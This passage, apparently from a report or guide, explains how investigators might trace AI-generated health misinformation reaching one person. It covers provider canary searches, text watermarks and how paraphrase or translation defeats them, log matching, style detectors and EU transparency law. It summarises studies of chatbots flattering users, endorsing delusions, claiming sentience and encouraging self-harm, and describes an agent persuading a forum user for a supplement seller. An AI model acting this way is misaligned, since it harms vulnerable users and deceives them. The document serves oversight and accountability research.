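The forum can avoid most of this by showing the marked post only to the suspect account or sending it as a private message. The provider should also compare the session's output with the forum's posts, which also helps to expose a copied ID.

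Even then, the account holder may not have run the agent. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes leaving fake cloud credentials on decoy servers. Thieves took 53 of them over six days and tried to use them on one of Amazon's hosted models within ten seconds of each theft. If the forum agent ran on a stolen key, the provider's records would identify the theft victim. The account could also belong to a company that resells access to the model, in which case the reseller would have to search its own logs for the customer.

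Police who already suspect someone may be able to find the provider from that person's computer. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that applications that use cloud-based models leave prompt logs on the machines where the applications run. The supplement seller's laptop could therefore contain both the provider's name and the instructions, but investigators would have to find the seller first.

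### Using it for influence on people

A planted canary works only if the agent is still active. Harassment and hacking often continue while people investigate them, but influence may be finished before anyone complains. If the operator shut the agent down in April, it won't read a marked post planted in November. If the agent is still active, a moderator should write the post instead of Mira, so that she isn't exposed to more of its arguments.

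Even if the canary works and a provider finds the account, the investigator still needs the log from March. Under OpenAI's 30-day retention rule for companies that build on its models, for example, a search in November could recover the agent's current instructions but not the ones it had when it argued with Mira. The operator may have rewritten the instructions since then or moved to another provider. Under a zero data retention agreement, the November search would not recover even the current instructions.

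The protocol doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model themselves. Chocron and colleagues argue that even sophisticated attackers often rely on hosted models because they want the best capabilities, citing an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes operators ranging from state services to lone individuals. But Anthropic mostly sees the people who chose its models, so its report can't establish how many other operators run their own.

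The argument is also weaker for persuasion than for hacking, because breaking into a government network may take a frontier model, while arguing about supplements doesn't. The small model that wrote the forum threads in the experiments can run on a good home computer. A seller who wanted to avoid investigators would lose fairly little by using a similar model.

A search that finds nothing proves very little, because the agent may use another provider or a self-hosted model, it may never have read the post, or the provider may have kept no log. The investigator should record which providers searched and what period each search covered, and leave the source marked as unknown in Mira's exposure record.

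A successful search could reveal the operator's instructions and other targets, but it would add almost nothing about Mira's exposure. The forum already has the posts she answered, and the provider can't tell which other posts she read or whether any of them changed her mind. If the operator spread a campaign over several accounts or providers, the authority would need several matches to see all of it.

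### Who may ask for a search

Anyone who can order a canary search can find out who has read a piece of text through an AI system. A government could put a marked sentence on an opposition group's website and ask providers which users' assistants had opened the page. A violent man could email a marked sentence to a former partner whose assistant reads her messages, then request a search by claiming that her agent was harassing him. Police already ask providers who typed certain words, but with a canary, the person asking also chooses the words and where to put them.

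Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from registered authorities, whose identity the provider can check and whose requests auditors can review. Victims would report to an authority and could not start a search themselves. This would stop the violent man from applying directly, but not a registered government that abused its access. Their examples of an authority include commercial entities, which seems too broad if registration alone lets a company learn a customer's name, because a supplement company could then identify a critic.

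It would be safer to separate the search from the disclosure. A forum could send the provider the marked text, the time and the posts it objects to. The provider could confirm a match and suspend the agent without telling the forum who owned it. To get the owner's name, someone would need a court order, and the provider would have to check that the session produced the posts before releasing it. Searches for semantic canaries should require a better justification than searches for a random string, because the provider has to run a classifier over many innocent people's conversations.

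Each request should also cover a short period, ideally only minutes before and after the agent read the post. The provider could record every search so that an independent auditor can check them, and publish how many it ran and how many led to a disclosure. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider won't alert the operator during an investigation, but it could still tell account holders afterwards, so that someone it had wrongly identified could object.

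They also assume that the provider searches honestly, which would be hard to rely on when the provider is running the agents itself, as in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI disclosed its role, and Fortune (2026) reports that it promised to notify the owners of other affected services directly, but those owners had to rely on OpenAI to tell them. An auditor could test a provider by running its own agent on the service, feeding it a canary, and checking whether the provider finds the session.

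Mira would still need an authority willing to take her case. Police might reasonably decide that a polite argument about nutrition is not a crime, so the list of registered authorities should include bodies that handle misleading health claims, such as medicines regulators.

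## Tracing AI text that arrives through feeds, summaries and other people

A canary works only on an agent that is still reading, so it can't trace the finished text that made up much of what reached Mira. The system that first produced a claim also may not have written the version she saw.

Suppose that in January 2026 a supplement seller asks a chatbot for a 600-word article. The article includes an invented claim that most patients who switched to the supplement stayed well for a year. The seller changes a few words and publishes it on a website. In April, a search summary condenses the article to "Some patients stay well on the supplement alone." Mira's friend reads the same summary and in May messages her that people apparently do fine on it.

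| Step | Evidence that may survive | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot writes the article | The provider's log; a watermark, if the provider adds one | Nothing yet |
| Website publishes it | The page or an archived copy; most of the watermark | The prompt, the session and the model's name |
| Search summary condenses it | The link to the page; the search company's record, if it keeps one | The original wording and its watermark |
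| Friend repeats it | The message and its date | The link, and any sign that AI was involved |

The investigator has to start at the bottom of this table and work up, because Mira has only the friend's message. The link in the search summary is the most useful item, because without it the investigator would have to guess which of many supplement pages the summary drew on.

The summary could also mislead someone tracing a claim, because the search company's own model writes it as new text and any watermark in it belongs to that company. They could use a match to correctly identify who wrote the sentence, but not to find where the claim came from.

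### How biased word choice becomes a signal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common kind of watermark, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to sort the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before the model picks one. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

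*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses typical settings, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a bias of 1.5 added to each green token's score. If the green tokens had a combined 25% chance of being chosen without the bias, it raises that chance to about 60%. If the next token is almost certain, such as the second half of a drug's name, the bias changes very little. The average share of green tokens across a whole text therefore falls between 25% and 60%, and I'll assume 45%.

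The usual test compares the number of green tokens with the number expected by chance. With *T* tokens, *g* of them green, and *γ* the green share of the vocabulary:

```
z = (g − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))
```

If a 200-token passage has 90 green tokens, chance alone would produce 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. So *z* is (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. Human writing would reach that score less than once in a billion passages if each token were an independent draw.

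| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from the article, unchanged | 200 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Two sentences copied from it | 50 | 23 | 3.4 |
| The passage after heavy rewording | 200 | 60 | 1.6 |

A detector that requires a score of 4 would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. It would catch the first passage and miss the other two. A weak signal can still be detected if the text is long enough, but at the reworded passage's rate of 30% green, the detector would need 1,200 tokens to reach 4.

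If every provider used its own watermark key, a match would point to one provider. Some watermarks also carry a short message. *WeaveMark* (2026) tests 16-bit messages, which allow 65,536 values. Those are enough to identify a provider and model version, but far too few to number every chat session.

Trying many keys increases the risk of a false match. Testing a text against twenty providers' keys, each with a 1 in 30,000 chance of a false match, gives a combined risk of about 1 in 1,500. A single detector has the same problem if it computes several scores and keeps the best, as *AliMark* (2026) does with its *z*-scores. In both cases, the threshold for declaring a match has to account for the number of attempts.

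### What editing and translation do to a watermark

The WeaveMark experiments used texts of 200 tokens. Cutting a text short or pasting part of it into another document did limited damage, because the surviving passages kept their original wording. Summarising it or translating it into another language and back did much more damage. After round-trip translation, WeaveMark's match rate was 36.6%, compared with 4.0% for the best competing method.

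Other tests found similar weaknesses. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that its watermark was harder to detect after paraphrasing, or after translation from English to Chinese and back, though longer texts recovered some of the signal. *SAMark* (2026) compares its watermark, which marks meaning at the sentence level, with ten others. Most of the others lost a detectable signal under extreme paraphrasing, and SAMark did much better.

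These papers mostly present the design that did best in their own comparison, so independent tests could show weaker results. Their tests also use passages much longer than most messages between friends. A two-sentence search summary would be hard to trace even if nobody had tried to hide its origin.

An investigator can sometimes avoid the problem by testing the earliest surviving version. The seller's page would be a much better sample than the summary, and if the seller had since rewritten the page, an archived copy from January would be better still. A negative result on any version means little, because the provider may never have added a watermark.

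### Matching a text against past outputs

A provider that keeps its outputs could search them for the text. Of the four methods here, only this one can lead directly to a session, and so to the prompt and the account.

An ordinary hash would match only exact copies. A provider can instead break each output into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and hash each sequence. Chatbot C's sentence "Many people do well on the supplement alone" contains four such sequences. If a website changed it to "Lots of people do well on the supplement alone", three of the four would remain. The friend's version, "people apparently do fine on it", contains none of them.

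To find that version, the provider would have to compare meanings, because a search for exact wording would be too strict to match the friend's message. It could convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for outputs with similar numbers. But thousands of users may have been told that some people do well on a supplement, so the search would return too many candidates to be useful.

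When a web page exactly matches a chatbot's reply, investigators still need to compare the dates of the two. If the reply is older, the page may have copied it. If the reply is newer, the chatbot may have found the page in a web search. The provider should also search what users typed, because a person could write an article and then paste it into a chatbot to check the grammar.

The method works only if the provider still has the outputs. Whoever runs the search can also use it to find the author of an anonymous letter, so it needs the same limits as a canary search.

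### Signed metadata and the clipboard

Signed provenance metadata would show where a file came from more clearly than a watermark would. The software that creates the file attaches a statement of what produced it and when, adds a hash of the contents, and signs both. For an image or a PDF, this could identify the AI system directly.

However, the statement is attached to the file, so it is lost when people copy only the text. When the seller pastes the chatbot's article into a website editor, only the characters and perhaps some formatting carry over. The friend's message has no file to attach a statement to. A screenshot creates a new image whose metadata, at best, describes the phone that took it.

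A website could publish a signed record of which AI system wrote an article, and a search engine could pass that record on with its summary. Honest publishers might do this, but a supplement seller has every reason not to. A missing record wouldn't show whether an AI wrote the article, because most human writing doesn't have one either.

### Guessing from style

If a text has no mark and nobody kept a copy, an investigator can try a classifier that estimates from style whether AI wrote it. Some classifiers learn from labelled examples of human and AI text, and others measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Neither kind needs the provider's help, so both are useful when the provider is unknown.

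The accuracy of AI-text detectors varies a great deal with the text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues tested several detectors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Binoculars caught only about 15% of the AI text in a benchmark of non-English writing. Open Pangram raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars on government and university pages but more on .com pages. The researchers excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, and the friend's sentence has only about 30.

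Detectors appear to do far better on news articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites an independent check in which the commercial Pangram detector wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts as AI-generated. I wouldn't assume the same rate for informal writing, such as forum posts with spelling mistakes.

Even a fairly good detector can produce many wrong flags. Suppose Mira's forum has 1,000 posts about the supplement and AI wrote 200 of them. A detector that catches 90% of AI posts will flag 180. If it also flags 5% of the other 800, it adds 40 wrong flags. So 40 of the 220 flags, about 18%, are wrong.

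| AI-written posts in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

The second row shows the same detector on a forum with less AI text. An investigator usually doesn't know which row applies, and so can't tell from the detector's advertised accuracy alone how likely a particular flag is to be right.

None of the 220 flags shows which AI system was used, either. The 180 correct flags could be on posts from twenty different chatbots. Some could also be on posts that a person wrote and AI polished, since many detectors group AI-edited text with AI-generated text.

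Testing thirty posts from the suspect account would be better than testing one, but the errors may repeat, because someone who naturally writes in a stiff, orderly way could trigger the detector every time. The detector can help the investigator choose which accounts to examine, but the investigator shouldn't use its results to name a system in Mira's exposure record.

### How much AI text people meet

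The share of AI text on the web matters here partly because it sets the base rate for whether a given page contains any. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They combined two detectors and corrected for false positives and false negatives, using test texts along with pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI writing. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

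Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same archive and reported a much lower figure. Researchers ran 490,000 English-language pages through Open Pangram, and about 10% of the pages sampled in July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or editing, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that these aren't a random subset.

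The two studies sampled and weighted pages differently, and Pew reported the detector's results without the error correction. Language probably doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. An investigator who needs a base rate should try both figures and see whether the conclusion changes.

Neither study measures how much AI text people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the web's most heavily linked sites and 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites. If people mostly visit well-known sites, they see less AI text than the overall figure suggests. Mira may be an exception, because a search for an obscure supplement could easily lead to obscure pages.

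The newspaper study examined 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American papers published online between June and September 2025. The AI detector Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 4% disclosed AI use. So readers can rarely tell from an article whether AI was used, and a missing disclosure is poor evidence that a person wrote it.

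*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of Reddit, notes that few researchers have measured AI text on social media. It cites an estimate that AI text makes up roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora, but those sites host longer writing than a typical feed.

Browsing records come closest to measuring exposure. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analysed one month of them and found that around six in ten respondents had visited a search page with an AI summary, though this doesn't establish that they read it. Such a record could confirm that Mira opened the page in April, which a count of AI text across the web can't do.

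### What the law requires for plain text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to put detectable, machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems on the market before then have until 2 December. Mira's eighteen months ended on 31 October, so her three providers had to mark the text she read only if it came from a system launched on or after 2 August.

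The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out a voluntary way to comply. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers that have signed it. The code requires two layers of marking for most content. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only one because it can't carry metadata. Signatories must watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

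Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), AI summaries and substantial paraphrases need marking, but AI translations and grammar corrections do not. The marking requirement also covers an agent's posts if people will read them.

| Text in Mira's case | Marking duty for a signatory, once the duty applies |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's 600-word article | Watermark |
| The same article after AI translation | None for the translation |
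| The two-sentence search summary | No watermark, because it is too short |
| The forum agent's long posts | Watermark |
| The friend's message | None |

The exemption for short text makes technical sense, since a watermark in thirty tokens would barely be readable, but it also covers much of what people repeat to one another. Exempting translations creates another gap, because translation also weakens any watermark in the original.

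The code makes logging optional, although a log would be more useful to an investigator than a watermark. A log could lead to a session, while a watermark will usually lead no further than a provider or model. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code treats logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, but not sufficient by itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking should concern how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects ordinary users, but it also means that even perfect compliance wouldn't reveal the seller's name.

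Reading the marks may be difficult too. According to PLMJ, the code restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detectors for free-form text, to specialists, so Mira's investigator might have to go through a regulator or a researcher. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each provider's tool in turn.

Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to label it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The seller might claim that changing a few words was a review. Under the code, signatories must name the responsible person and document how they organise reviews, but they need not record each review.

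California's AI Transparency Act will not help with any of this. It takes effect on 2 August 2026 and covers publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, but not AI-generated text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The free detection tool it requires is for images, video and audio (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). From January 2027, large platforms must also let users inspect provenance information. If the seller had made a fake video of a doctor, Californian law might have helped to trace it, but the article can circulate unmarked.

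### When a friend passes it on

Mira's only record of the claim is the friend's message in May, so the investigator will naturally ask the friend where the claim came from, but the friend may be sincerely mistaken.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the sea, and then to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and were asked whether they had come up with each idea, and written each sentence, alone or with AI.

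| Source of the idea | Source of the wording | Correctly recalled the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% |

The last row is closest to what the friend did, which was to take an idea from AI and put it in their own words. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have been right about half the time, but people were right only 37.7% of the time. They mostly claimed the AI's ideas as their own. They also overestimated how well they had done.

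The experiment differs from Mira's case in ways that could matter. The participants were paid to write about neutral problems and had no personal stake in the ideas. A person might remember a frightening claim about a friend's illness along with its source. But the investigator is asking after five months, while the researchers asked after about a week.

Zindulka and colleagues also included sentences that participants had never seen. When these concerned a problem the participant had worked on, people correctly rejected only 60.8% of them and "remembered" the rest. An investigator who shows Mira a list of possible chatbot answers and asks which ones she read could therefore lead her to "remember" answers she never read. It would be safer to ask her and her friend what they remember, write it down, and only then open the browser history and chat accounts.

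Chatbots may also obscure where an idea came from by crediting users with ideas they didn't have. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) calls this "attribution laundering". A user types a vague thought, the model develops it into a conclusion, and the reply opens with praise for the user's insight. Tuor argues that people who believe they reached a conclusion themselves lose the distance they would keep from a machine's advice.

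The argument is plausible, but the essay contains no experiment, and Tuor wrote it with Claude, which produced 72% of the text by his own colour-coded count. The memory experiment supports one part of the argument, that people claim AI ideas as their own. It didn't test whether praise makes this worse or whether people hold such ideas more firmly.

The possibility still affects how an investigator should treat Mira's account. She may say that she worked out for herself that the supplement was enough, and chatbot C's replies may agree with her. If provider C's log survives, the investigator can look for where the idea first appears and see who wrote it. Even if Mira wrote it, she may have got the idea from the friend's message or the search summary the day before.

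## Reading a long transcript for patterns of influence

An investigator can find the first mention of the supplement in provider C's log in seconds, but judging how chatbot C handled Mira's doubts over eighteen months takes much longer. At four chats a week and 14 messages a chat, her log has about 4,400 messages. Reading them at thirty seconds each would take about 37 hours, roughly a working week. One log that researchers have studied has 121,415 messages, which would take about 25 working weeks at the same pace.

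Quoting only the worst replies can mislead a reader about the rest of the transcript. Suppose 27 of chatbot C's about 2,200 replies discouraged treatment. Those 27 would fill several pages, and a reader would probably assume that the rest were similar. Provider C could fill just as many pages with the chatbot's warnings. The investigator needs counts to show which selection is more typical.

### How researchers coded 391,562 messages

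Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, counted such patterns in the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. The researchers read the logs and wrote 28 codes. Each code defines something a message might do, such as claim that the chatbot has feelings, and gives examples of what counts and what doesn't.

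The logs were too long to code by hand, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash coded them. For each code, it read a message along with the three before it and scored how well the message matched the code from 0 to 10. A score of at least seven counted as a match, but some codes, including those about harm, required at least nine.

To check the AI, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that it had flagged and ten at random. Three of them rated each message without seeing the AI's answer. The majority view compares with the AI's as follows:

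| | Humans: yes | Humans: no |
|---|---|---|
| AI: yes | 183 | 116 |
| AI: no | 8 | 253 |

They agreed on 436 of 560 messages, or 77.9%. Some of that agreement is luck, because two raters who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The humans said yes to 34% of the messages and the AI to 53%. At those rates, they would agree on 48.9% of messages by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57 (0.566 before rounding), on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters reached 0.613 among themselves on a similar measure, so the AI did nearly as well as could be expected.

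But the AI made far more false flags than misses, 116 compared with eight. Among the 280 messages picked at random, it flagged 49 and the humans flagged 25, so a count based on the AI's flags could be about twice as high as a human one. Error rates also varied widely between codes. Only one of the AI's 14 flags for claims of sentience was wrong, compared with nine of 13 for telling users that they or their ideas had grand significance. These figures are rough because there were only 20 messages per code.

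Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics, or to pick out messages for people to read. It can't establish that a particular reply to Mira was sycophantic. For the most sensitive codes, they checked every flag themselves and upheld 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent ones. An investigator who uses AI as a filter should also read a random sample of the messages it didn't flag, because the tool missed six of the 25 random messages that humans had marked.

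### What they found

Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs. Both figures are averages of the rates in each person's log, so someone with 125 messages counts as much as the person with 121,415, who supplied 31% of the total. Pooling all the messages gives about 15% and 24%. Either method is defensible, but an investigator should say which one was used for a given percentage.

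The paper's text reports signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, though a figure caption says more than 70%. The category is broad and includes encouragement and summarising what the user has just said, both of which a good nurse might do. Nobody coded ordinary users' chats in the same way, so it isn't clear whether 80% is unusual.

When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through. Because the second half of a long conversation is always longer than the second half of a short one, this result mostly shows that such messages occur in long conversations. Affection could be a cause or a consequence of the length.

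The sample was also self-selected. The participants already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers also excluded logs with no sign of delusions, so they couldn't find out how many people hear similar things from a chatbot without being harmed.

### Whether the user or the chatbot leads

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 users' logs to study how users and chatbots influenced each other. They tested whether delusional messages from one side helped predict later ones from the other, beyond what the other side's own history predicted. A model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the logs better than one in which chatbots only echoed users.

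Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next replies, but it faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first and lasted somewhat longer. The strongest effect overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. For about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its own earlier delusional messages raised the estimated odds of another at least sevenfold. The chatbot's estimated effect on users was that strong for only 0.8% of users' messages.

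Mehta and colleagues warn that earlier messages can predict later ones without causing them. A sleepless week could make a user's messages stranger and also change how the chatbot replies. A conversation that stays on one strange subject could also make it look as if the chatbot were influencing itself. The labels record what people wrote, which may not be what they believed. If chatbot C regularly expressed doubts about doctors before Mira did, that would be a reason to investigate whether it influenced her, but it wouldn't prove that it had.

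Users also choose which chatbot to talk to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes experiments in which most people who had a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones. It was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, though they didn't think its advice was better. If Mira drifted from a chatbot that argued with her to one that agreed, that choice is part of her own contribution to how she was influenced.

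The model needs only a yes or no for each message, so a provider could share the labels without the text. This would expose less of Mira's life, but the investigator couldn't check the labels. Mehta and colleagues also consider their method unfit for diagnosis or screening.

### Replaying the conversation to another model

In a real conversation, each side reacts to the other, which makes their contributions hard to separate. A replay keeps the user's words fixed and changes only the model.

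Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval* with 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each, from 18 users in the same collection of logs. They gave a model the history up to one of the user's messages, had it write one reply, and had GPT-5.1 score the reply on one of 16 codes. For the next test they went back to the original transcript, so every model was given the same words. Any consistent difference between models on these tests therefore comes from the models.

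The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour, in histories the researchers had chosen because the original chatbot showed it.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Implied it was sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
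| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer models were not always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models and those that reasoned before replying weren't reliably better either.

In the first two rows, GPT-4o's rerun replies did far better than the original ones, most of which it also wrote. One reason is that a chatbot's replies vary, so if researchers choose conversations where it behaved badly, a second attempt will usually look better. The rerun also lacked the original hidden instructions and memory. The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer comparison for GPT-5.4 than the original transcripts are.

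Short replays can also make a model look safer than it is. When Moore, Mock and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the histories, the rate at which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

Provider C could run a better test for Mira. It could give her question of 14 November, with everything that came before it, to the October and November versions of its model, 50 times each. If the October version gave a warning 45 times and the November version 20 times, the change in the model had made warnings less likely. The provider could then rerun the November version without her remarks about distrusting doctors. If the warnings increased, her remarks had also made them less likely. Outsiders could only approximate this test, because it requires the old models, the hidden instructions and the memory note as it stood that day.

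Even with more data, a replay can't show whether a warning would have changed Mira's mind, because she can't answer the new replies.

### How common this is in ordinary chats

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides a base rate for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, moral judgments or actions. Claude models rated 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from about a week in December 2025 for this potential. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

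Severe potential to distort reality, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because people don't always come back to tell the chatbot what they did. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions was much more common in some subjects, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health.

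The ratio of 15.5% to 0.076% would be meaningless, because one figure counts messages, the other counts conversations, and their definitions differ. The 5% figure for health is the most relevant to Mira, but Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately and so could miss influence that built up over months. Their accuracy check was also lenient. Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

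In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with more potential for distortion got more approval than average. So if Mira thanked chatbot C for a reply, her thanks are weak evidence that the reply was good for her.

### A procedure for Mira's log

1. Write the codes before reading the log, and include good conduct such as urging her to see a doctor. Otherwise the investigator may fit the definitions to the worst replies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a ready-made measure with three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In its experiment, highly sycophantic chatbots differed from less sycophantic ones by about 2.2 standard deviations on uncritical agreement but only half of one on excitement, so a cheerful tone alone says little.
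2. Cover the whole period. People could read all of Mira's log, but for a much longer one they should sample every month and then read the important weeks in full. They should also keep every branch, unlike Moore and colleagues, who followed only one branch of each ChatGPT conversation.
3. Don't tell the coders what happened to her. Someone who knows that she stopped treatment may see hints of it everywhere. Each coder should get a message with only the earlier ones for context and no dates. At least two people should code independently, and the investigator should report their agreement for each code.
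4. Compare chatbot C's later replies with its earlier ones to her, and with its replies on other subjects. If it agreed just as readily about recipes, its agreement about the supplement was probably a general habit.
5. Report the counter-examples. In the delusional-spirals logs, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help after 56.4% of users' messages about suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. Readers need both figures to judge how the chatbots behaved.

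The results for chatbot C might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Months | Replies about her treatment | Discouraged it | Urged her to see a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 120 | 1 (1%) | 54 (45%) |
| 7 to 12 | 150 | 18 (12%) | 30 (20%) |
| 13 to 18 | 160 | 8 (5%) | 16 (10%) |

If her family's lawyer quoted only the 27 discouraging replies, a court wouldn't learn about the 100 that advised her to see a doctor. But provider C would also mislead the court if it cited only that total, because the share of replies that did so fell from 45% to 10%. A search of the log for harmful messages would miss that fall, since a reply that doesn't mention a doctor looks harmless.

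## Estimating whether the exposure changed the person's beliefs

Even if the coding is right and chatbot C did gradually stop urging Mira to see a doctor, the investigator still has to find out whether this changed her beliefs. No log records what she would have believed in the eighteenth month if chatbot C had kept urging her, so the investigator has to estimate it from what happened to other people or from what Mira believed before the exposure.

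### Why the order of events is not enough

If Mira's belief in the supplement grew stronger after she talked to chatbot C, the chatbot may have caused the change. But her drug may also have left her too tired to work, which could have both made her doubt the treatment and kept her up at night talking to a chatbot. Statisticians call it confounding when something else causes both the exposure and the outcome.

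Confounding can make a harmless chatbot look harmful. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's beliefs, but 60% of its users already distrust doctors, compared with 20% of non-users. Suppose also that 40% of people who distrust doctors come to believe in the supplement, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 28% of users adopt the belief (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%), compared with 16% of non-users. An investigator who saw only those two figures might blame the chatbot for the whole difference.

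The belief may also have prompted the chat, which is called reverse causation, since people tend to ask about what they already suspect. When Mira asked whether the supplement could replace her treatment, the idea had occurred to her before the chatbot replied.

Choosing to use a chatbot can matter too. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) uses a four-week trial that Fang and colleagues also reported on. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some on set topics and others on whatever they liked. The paper's main finding is that the chatbot's emotional support was better only when people had chosen it, but it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. So an investigator who compares people who sought out a chatbot with people who didn't will partly be measuring the difference between those two kinds of people.

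The feedback between Mira and her chatbots makes the problem harder. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes how an ideal reasoner would respond to a chatbot that keeps supplying confirmation, and tests the idea on people trying to discover a rule with an AI's help. Someone who counts each agreeable reply as fresh evidence will become more certain, even if the replies mostly repeat their own guess.

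*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models the same loop with simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly. Sycophancy still made false beliefs spiral more often, even when the chatbot could state only facts and the user knew it might be sycophantic. A simulation can't establish how often this happens to real people, but the result means an investigator can't rule out influence by showing that every statement in chatbot C's replies was true.

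### What experiments have found

Researchers can avoid confounding and reverse causation by randomly assigning people to have the persuasive conversation or not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

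Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated their views again. In this group, AI had originally raised agreement by 12.9 points more than the control chat did, and 1.9 points of that effect remained at the follow-up. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution than the main results.

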